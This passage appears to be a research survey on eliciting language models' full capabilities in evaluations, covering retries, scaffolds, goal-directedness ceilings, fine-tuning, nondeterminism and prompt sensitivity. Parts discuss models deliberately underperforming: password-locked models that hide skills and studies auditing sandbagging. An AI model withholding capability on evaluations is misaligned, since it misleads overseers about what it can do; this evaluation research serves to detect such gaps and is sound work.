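A retry is blind if the model gets it regardless of how the last attempt went and isn't told the result. Telling the model that its first answer was wrong gives it information about the right one. On a yes-or-no question, the model can then switch its answer and get full marks without knowing the subject. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and avoids its rejected choice succeeds within two attempts 50% of the time, compared with 44% for two blind guesses.

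A retry message can reveal that an answer was wrong without stating it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models with messages such as "Let's try again", which it sent only after incorrect answers, so the model can learn that such a message means its last answer was wrong. Retrying only after incorrect answers also prevents the model from replacing correct ones.

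The value of feedback is easy to overstate without a comparison to a blind retry, in which the model tries again without feedback. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to flag 877 solutions as possibly defective, though 57.6% of them were correct. After a retry with feedback pointing to the suspect steps, 71.2% were correct, and with fuller feedback, 76.2% were. The paper acknowledges that the overall gain includes whatever a second attempt would have achieved on its own. The 5-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is still informative, since both included a retry.

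Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran the missing comparison on mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. For each theorem, they started from a failed proof and gave the model four new, independent attempts, varying only what the prompt revealed about the failure. The table shows how many theorems each model proved at least once.

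| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to give a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The notice and the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The notice, the failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

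No kind of feedback worked better than a fresh attempt. Telling the models only that a proof had failed didn't help, perhaps because ruling out one proof leaves countless others. Showing them the failed proof made them do worse, perhaps partly because they copied it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its old proof in 60.8% of new attempts.

The error message did contain useful information for Qwen. When Li and Li showed it the failed proof with the correct error message, it proved 40 theorems, compared with 26 or 27 when the message came from a different theorem. Most of this benefit came from proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean, where the message drew attention to the outdated syntax. But the message only made up for the harm done by showing Qwen the failed proof.

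Longer runs on 11 theorems per model gave a similar result. After 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover had succeeded in 24.5% of runs when it could see its earlier proofs and errors, compared with an estimated 75.3% for fresh attempts. For Qwen the figures were 44.5% and 62.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each attempt with a history used more than 9,000 input tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh one, and feedback had no advantage at equal token budgets. In this setting, at least, fresh attempts are easier to interpret than feedback and elicit at least as much ability.

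### Memory, tools and whole scaffolds

An agent's history can outgrow its context window. Fan and colleagues compared runs that ended when this happened with runs in which the scaffold trimmed or summarised old material. With a 32,000-token window, the unmanaged runs overflowed on 78.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and managing the history raised the average score by 35.7 points. With a 128,000-token window, overflow fell to 8.7% and the gain to 2.7 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect with a 20,480-token window. A scaffold that shortened old results and intervened when the agent stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Most of the default failures in Fan and colleagues' small windows occurred because the software ended the run, not because the model withheld effort.

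Memory can also supply information by carrying lessons from one task to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a test of such memory needs at least three arms: distilled lessons, the raw record of earlier runs, and an empty memory. The raw record is needed because it might help just as much as the distilled lessons. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that all five of its agents reached good solutions faster when they kept their memory between research tasks. No agent kept an advantage once the comparison matched the number of candidate solutions and removed the head start from a quicker and better first solution.

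Tools usually add the most. In Liu's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, they accounted for 70% of the total effect of the five additions on fact questions.

Sometimes, however, a tool only gives the model a familiar way of working. Fan and colleagues tested models with a command line alone and with added ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. The command line could already do most of what these tools did. Nemotron-3 30B solved 10.2% of the SWE-bench tasks with the command line alone and 25.2% with the extra tools. On a second benchmark, 66% of this model's runs with the command line alone ended after it called tools that weren't available. The largest Nemotron model did better with the command line alone, scoring 69.4% against 65.8% with the extra tools.

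Comparisons of whole scaffolds combine all these effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps. It used the same questions for every model, planned three attempts at each, and kept reasoning off. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points higher when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so neither figure isolates the effect of planning or review.

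Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences between three coding scaffolds that developers use. They ran seven models with the same step limit and no network access. On 45 hard repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run with nothing changed. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 37 and 38 in the other two.

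Some models were exceptions. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 34 OpenCode runs ended because of this. With a larger limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though that difference could be due to chance.

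METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no significant advantage for specialised scaffolds over METR's general ones. Each model had the same token budget with both kinds of scaffold, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR thought that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might still improve their results moderately. Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ widely in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rate but up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task.

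### When the task arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. The researchers split each full instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran every instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

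Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting and rewording the instruction had lost little information. Scores fell over several turns even though the scoring favoured those conversations by counting the best answer from any turn.

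Laban and colleagues then measured the models' best performance and their consistency separately. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In staged conversations, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but they had good runs much less often.

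This is a difference between maximum and typical performance, but low effort doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models tended to answer before they had all the requirements, guess the missing ones, and build on their own mistakes, much as Li and Li's models copied their failed proofs. The two reasoning models got worse like the rest. Warning the models in the system prompt that instructions might be incomplete and arrive over several turns improved performance by only about 1%. A final message that restated every requirement and said the earlier answers were wrong helped more, but not as much as giving the full instruction at the start. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

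Aptitude has some of the same problems as pass@k. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an average of 20 but an aptitude of 100. If its true success rate is 20%, it has a 62% chance of scoring 100, because it needs at least two successes in ten runs. Sackett would not have called this maximum performance, because the model can't produce it on demand. But comparing aptitude and average scores in both arms can help explain a gap. If an added instruction raises the average and leaves aptitude unchanged, the model could already do the work on its better default runs, and the instruction made those runs more common.

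## Can a model's ceiling be estimated without asking it to try harder?

The comparisons so far all need an elicited arm, but a model's ceiling can also be estimated from its component skills. The evaluator tests each skill separately, calculates how well the whole task would go if the model used those skills fully, and compares this ceiling with the model's actual result. Suppose a model measures a block accurately when that is its only job, but carelessly when it needs the heights to build a tower. If the tower is too short, an inability to measure doesn't explain why.

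Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed this method. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An earlier project by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, had counted competence as part of goal-directedness, so a weak model would score low however fully it used its skills. Everitt and colleagues remove competence by dividing by the ceiling:

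goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted ceiling − random)

All three terms are average results on the task, and "random" is the result of choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated its skills.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of five blocks, with heights of 9.5, 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 cm. Two blocks picked at random give an average tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest give 18 cm. If the model measures well enough on its own to identify the two tallest, its predicted ceiling is 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, as they would if it always paired the tallest block with the third-tallest, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. Another model might measure so badly that its predicted ceiling was 16.5 cm, and it would then score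 1 for the same towers.

### Simulating full use of a skill

In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, models work with blocks in a text environment, issuing commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b". Each block has a random height between 5 and 10 cm. A measurement returns the true height plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The prompt states that readings are noisy, that repeating them improves the estimate, and that the model can take any number of them.

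| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, although 20% of actions go wrong and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
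| Combined Task | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All five |

To predict the ceiling for Information Gathering, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its error. In one such run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and submitted the average, 9.26. The true height was 9.46, so it was off by 0.2 cm. The simulation then uses a collection of these errors:

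1. Take the block heights from one of the model's actual tower-building runs, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw one of the model's recorded errors at random and add it to the true height. This gives an estimate as good or bad as the model's own.
3. Pick the two blocks with the highest estimates.
4. Add up the true heights of those two blocks. This is what the model would have built if it had measured as well as it does alone.
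5. Add up the true heights of two blocks picked at random.
6. Repeat 10,000 times and average the three results.

With the five blocks above, the errors might make the 8.5 cm block look like 7.6 cm and the 7 cm block look like 7.8 cm. The simulated builder would then choose the wrong one and get 16.5 cm. These errors lower the model's ceiling because it makes them even when measuring is its only task.

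A commenter on an online forum asked how the method could work for Information Gathering, which has only one component skill. The simulation applies that skill once per block and assumes that the model then chooses and stacks the two best blocks correctly. This assumption is safe for two blocks, but any stacking mistake would lower the score even if the model had not neglected its measurements.

The two-tower tasks need more steps. When the researchers ask for every way to divide the blocks (there are 7 with four blocks and 15 with five), a model may list only some of them. The simulation generates as many random arrangements as the model lists, adds the model's usual errors in working out their heights, and picks the one that looks best. It then adds the model's usual errors in selecting an arrangement and, where the task requires it, in building one.

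### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and each component test with 30 random seeds for 3, 4 and 5 blocks. They excluded runs that the model did not finish within a step limit, usually about 100 steps. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

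Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their apparent shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined Task were small enough to be due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. It could have built better towers. Averaging four readings per block would have halved the noise. A 7 cm block will look taller than an 8.5 cm block about 9% of the time with one reading each, but about 0.3% of the time with four.

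But a low count doesn't always mean the model neglected the task. In another run with four blocks, the same model measured two of them once each and the two that looked tallest four times each, then built the best possible tower. It needed to know which blocks were tallest, not the exact height of each, so taking fewer readings of the short ones was sensible. The goal-directedness score allows for this because it depends on the height of the tower, not on the number of readings.

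Models often do worse when the context is long, and larger tasks make the context longer. To test this explanation, the researchers had the Gemini models estimate the blocks' heights one after another and then build, all in a single conversation. These conversations were at least as long as the ordinary ones, but the models generally did better, so length can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. The test also led the models through the plan, which may have helped, although in the logs they nearly always had the right plan without this guidance.

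The results for Plan and Execute show how the score differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well in the larger task as when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than other models in the larger one.

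The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a separate test in which a 15-block tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model.

On Information Gathering, a system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, and one telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance, especially with five blocks. The encouraged model still fell well short of its predicted ceiling, so an evaluator who used this prompt to measure its best effort would have underestimated what it could do. The shortfall is a little surprising for a model with one of the two highest scores. Averaging over three, four and five blocks may have hidden a larger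 shortfall on the hardest version.

Thomas Kwa, in a forum post titled *GDM paper*, objected that the test was already mostly saturated, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95% and even GPT-4 scored above 70%. With scores already this high, the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. He still thought the measure could be useful for checking elicitation. If a model usually scores near 1 but scores much lower on a particular evaluation, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the evaluation has not brought out the model's best work.

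The score is also sensitive to small differences when the ceiling is close to chance. With three blocks, random towers average 15 cm and perfect ones only 16.25 cm, so a model with perfect measurements scores 8 percentage points lower if its towers are a millimetre shorter on average.

### Can a model that does the parts do the whole?

The predicted ceiling assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. This is easy to check in the block tasks, and Everitt and colleagues found that the models almost always knew to measure first and then compare arrangements. But on the three two-tower tasks, the researchers had to add a nudge before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

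On harder tasks, a model may be able to do each part but not combine them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave six models 354 mathematics problems that a stronger model had broken into intermediate steps. They tested each step separately, then the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus the correct answer to each step. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to the steps. Removing problems with likely grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

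In one case, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. An evaluator who predicted its ceiling from the two steps would have expected it to succeed and might have concluded that it wasn't using its skills. But Wang and colleagues had not separately tested the last step, which combines the intermediate results, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Qwen3-8B may have been unable to do that step.

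These percentages overstate how common the problem is in general, because the researchers selected problems on which one of the six models solved the steps but failed the whole. The finding still shows that a ceiling estimated from a model's skill at the tested parts may be one the model can't reach.

A theoretical argument in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why. Partway through a compound task, a model has to make decisions based on its earlier results. Tests of one skill at a time may never include such decisions, so a low error rate on those tests puts no limit on the error rate for these decisions. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared training methods that left models with indistinguishable knowledge of individual facts, and found a 47-point gap in how well two of the models combined those facts.

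The assumption is reasonable for towers of two blocks, because combining the parts is so simple. It is much less reasonable for a research project or a large program. Kwa's other criticism was that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into parts and the result can be calculated from how well each part goes. No formula predicts the quality of an essay from separate scores for spelling, knowledge and argument. Everitt and colleagues accept that many tasks don't divide in this way, and rely on the hope that a model's score on tasks that do will carry over to the others. They tested four tasks in one domain, though ideally they would test hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

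### Effort on the small tasks

The method also assumes that models need less motivation for a small task than for a large one. If a model gives less than its best effort even when it has only one height to estimate, its recorded errors will be too large and its predicted ceiling too low. A model that withheld effort equally on the small tasks and the full task could still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the length of the context would have explained the shortfall. This shows that models used their skills more fully on the small tasks than on the large ones, but not that they used them fully on the small ones. The researchers also treat the number of readings in the height-estimation test as a second measure of goal-directedness, and found that models with lower scores tended to take fewer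 readings. If those models were already measuring too little when they had nothing else to do, their true ceilings were higher than the simulation predicted, and the scores understate the real differences between models.

Even a correct ceiling applies only to the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking twenty readings of a toy block. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be specified in more or less detail. Building the tallest tower is a different goal from building a tall one without taking too long, and the same behaviour could show full effort towards the second but only partial effort towards the first. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for capability could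 in theory solve one problem with earlier measures, which couldn't distinguish a model that lacks a goal from one that lacks the means to reach it. A score below 1 is therefore evidence that the model did less than it could towards the stated goal, but the model may have been pursuing a different one.

### Noisy measurements with newer models

The eight models are old now, but Karim and Keon (2026) ran a related test on newer ones in *Explore or Confirm?*. They gave five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. Each measurement was noisy, and the model could use it to test a new candidate or retest an old one. The researchers compared the models with simple scripted strategies. On an artificial set of candidates, two scripts without inside information used 24% and 38% of their measurements for retests.

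| Model | Share of measurements spent on repeats |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |

All five models chose worse candidates, on average, than the scripts did. The models that kept repeating measurements did so because they had run short of new candidates worth testing, not because they were especially diligent. They repeated themselves much less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten candidates. So the number of readings isn't a simple gauge of effort.

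Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like the models in the block tasks, because it based its final choice on a single reading in 78% of its runs. But it sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens before placing one round of orders, which is hard to describe as low effort. It seems to have been poor at judging when one reading was enough. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, similarly suggests that agents stop investigating too early because it is hard to know when they have enough evidence. It cites an earlier study in which search agents answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

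This could also explain some of the shortfall in the block tasks. The models took more readings when asked only for a height, so they could recognise that repetition helped, but they may not have recognised that a tower called for equally careful measurement. Karim and Keon's results don't settle this, because their models had a limited supply of measurements and a good reason to save them, while Everitt and colleagues' models could measure without penalty.

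Stopping too early also affects much longer tasks. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often explored too little and settled on an approach too quickly. The researchers blocked them from writing their papers for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed too quickly to unpromising ideas. Nobody can calculate a research project's ceiling from its parts, so this observation can't be turned into a score.

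In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a complete map of a maze, so that it had no information to gather, and compared its moves with the best possible route. They chose complete maps because even leading models wandered back and forth when part of the maze was hidden, which made it hard to distinguish inability from a lack of goal-directedness. But the best possible route is the same for every model, so their comparison doesn't adjust for what gpt-oss-20b was able to do.

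### Fine-tuning as an estimate of the ceiling

An evaluator can also estimate a model's ceiling by fine-tuning, which doesn't require dividing the task into parts. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on examples of the task done well, then tests the copy on new examples. The copy's score is an estimate of what the original could have achieved. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn considered doing this with GPT-4 to find out how goal-directed it could be. The difficulty is that training might teach the copy to do something the original couldn't.

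Prompts that contain the answer raise the same difficulty. In an example from Greenblatt and Roger, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words is allowed to ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Training examples can likewise either get the model to use what it already knows or teach it the answers.

A password-locked model already has the skill, so training that restores its performance, up to the level it reaches with the password, is revealing that skill. Greenblatt and Roger often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single demonstration when the task was to write a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, but they needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a written solution is more informative, which is consistent with the correct choice among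 four options carrying at most two bits of information. The number of examples is therefore a poor test of whether training revealed a skill or taught it.

How far the improvement spreads is more informative. Greenblatt and Roger trained locked models on one kind of problem and found that performance usually recovered on other kinds too, sometimes even when each kind had its own password. A few algebra examples can't teach a model to write programs, so if training on them also improves its programming, it probably had that skill already.

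A fine-tuned score can also fall below the model's ceiling. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. Training with rewards sometimes failed to improve a locked model at all if it started with almost no correct answers, because there was little to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with other ways of recovering password-protected skills. According to its summary, fine-tuning worked best. Showing worked examples in the prompt, or writing the first words of the answer for the model, worked reasonably well. Adjusting the model's internal activations was ineffective.

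### When does training teach a new skill?

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) start from the answers a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts before training. Training elicits a capability if it makes those answers more common, and creates one if it lets the model produce answers outside that set. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts before training and in half of its attempts afterwards, its success rate has risen a hundredfold, but on this account the training only elicited the skill. An evaluator who had tried the original model once would probably have seen it fail.

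The boundary depends on how many attempts count as realistic, since a model that fails 200 times might succeed within the next 200. It doesn't depend on the training method. Rewards can just make an existing behaviour more frequent, and demonstrations can contain solutions the model would never have found.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how many bits the correct answer costs, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. Excess description length is the sum of these costs, minus what the same number of new examples would cost after training:

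excess description length = Σ (cost of each answer before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after one example, so its total loss is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily throughout training and averages 0.55 bits per answer, which leaves 550 − 100 = 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model needed only a hint about something it could already do, while the second seems to have learned the task from the examples.

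*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that, for existing skills, a few bits in a single example can often produce a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters are trained, and reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. So few parameters leave little room to store a new skill. Neither result gives a sharp threshold, and some of what a model learns early in training may be only the format of the answers.

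Even if a skill takes less than one bit to unlock, the model may have been unable to use it before fine-tuning, however it was prompted, rather than withholding effort. Fine-tuning is a good way to estimate what someone who can retrain the model might get from it, and is usually stronger evidence of that than a forceful prompt. But it may overestimate what the original model could have done on request.

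Training may also miss skills that are harder to reach than the ones researchers hide on purpose. Greenblatt and Roger found that small models trained with a password lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that were locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, so success with them doesn't guarantee that the same training would reveal everything an ordinary model can do.

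## How can a real gap be told from prompt sensitivity and chance?

An evaluator can find a gap between default and elicited scores even when the added instruction does nothing. The model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and its score may change with wording unrelated to effort. The evaluator needs to know how large both effects are before attributing a gain to the instruction.

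### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Random sampling explains why answers differ at temperatures above 0. In practice, outputs also vary at a temperature of 0, even though the software then draws nothing at random and the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Researchers have often relied on a temperature of 0 to make outputs deterministic, as in the experiments with tips in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*.

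Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to how computers add. Computers round each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score.

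The order of these additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. Users can't control how many other requests the server is handling, so the same prompt sent twice can get slightly different token scores. The top token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, their order can switch, and the model then continues from different text.

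The researchers asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. An evaluator who uses a company's hosted model can't make this change.

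Identical outputs would not remove the underlying problem, because a model that is almost equally likely to produce a right answer and a wrong one would then give the same one every time, hiding how close the other came. A temperature of 0 can also hurt performance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0.

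### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and his colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each setup ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at 0. The highest and lowest scores from identical setups differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold at a temperature of 0.

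Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In two runs on the same task at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Scores on individual tasks vary more between runs than total scores do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, an agent's overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while its score on a single task varied by an average of 6.9 to 13.2 points. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding model five times on 32 scenarios. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale,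 but the model passed 16 of the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time.

*WatchPoint* (2026) contains an accidental test of the same thing. It compared a web-development agent working alone with the same agent receiving feedback from a simulated user. The user commented only after a failed first attempt, so the conditions for first attempts were identical. Even so, at a temperature of 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on one first attempt and failed on the other. Liu and Han found a similar median, 13%, for repeated runs of coding agents.

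The version, load and routing behind a hosted model may also change at any time without the user knowing (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*). An evaluator who does all the default runs on Monday and all the elicited runs on Thursday could mistake such a change for an effect of the prompt. Alternating default and elicited runs avoids this.

### How much irrelevant wording matters

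Prompt sensitivity became a well-known problem around 2024. Melanie Sclar and her colleagues found that formatting choices alone could spread accuracy over 76 percentage points (cited in Messing, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026). *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) showed that paraphrasing the instructions changed how models compared with one another, and called for evaluations that use many prompts. The effect appeared both with machine-written paraphrases, which the models might have seen in training, and with paraphrases that people wrote after the models were trained.

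Most of the early evidence came from smaller models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer and larger ones, using changes that left the correct answer the same. The table shows how many points each model lost with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
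|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The added text included personas and emotional phrases, which resemble the encouragement people use to elicit more effort. If such text can lower GPT-5's score by nearly 5 points, a 4-point gain from a completeness demand is not strong evidence of a real gap. However, the figures overstate the usual effect, since each comes from the worst variant in its group. Romanou and colleagues also ran each variant only once, so some of the loss is due to chance, and they describe their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

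Other studies measured smaller effects from prompt wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 4 points on two sets of questions. Messing tried four prompts on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: one just asked for the answer, one described an expert persona and a detailed method, and one demanded a single letter. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equivalent to within 2 points across all three, but both models got about 98% right, so their scores had little room to vary.

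Open-ended tasks seem to be more sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of model outputs, and Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the same request. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase and colleagues attribute 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 11% to differences between repeated runs of the same model. Their prompts used different strategies, so not all of them were paraphrases. For fluency, repeated runs accounted for 34% of the variation. An evaluator may therefore need more prompts to measure originality and more runs to measure fluency.

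A prompt format can also make a capable model look incapable. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when the prompt included worked examples. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the true share of about half. An evaluator who used the first prompt as the default and the second as the elicited prompt would find a large gap, even though the second didn't ask for more effort.

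A small average effect can hide large effects on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The success rate differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Sampling error can't plausibly explain differences that large with 100 runs per prompt. Over the whole test, the differences nearly cancelled out, and politeness had no significant effect on GPT-4o's score. Testing only the questions at one extreme would have wrongly suggested that politeness has a large overall effect.

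### How much of the effect comes from grading

Some prompt sensitivity comes from the grading rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. One was the traditional method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. In the other, the model wrote its answer and a second model judged whether it matched the correct one.

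On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% with the traditional grading method, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the model judge. On mathematics problems the two methods were about equally stable, because the traditional grader for those problems could recognise different ways of writing the same expression. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of grading.

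This is convincing for average scores on those benchmarks, but less so for single questions. When human annotators checked a sample of the answers, only 52% of the graduate-level science questions received the same verdict for all 12 templates. An evaluator judging whether a model could have done a particular task still has to account for the prompt's wording.

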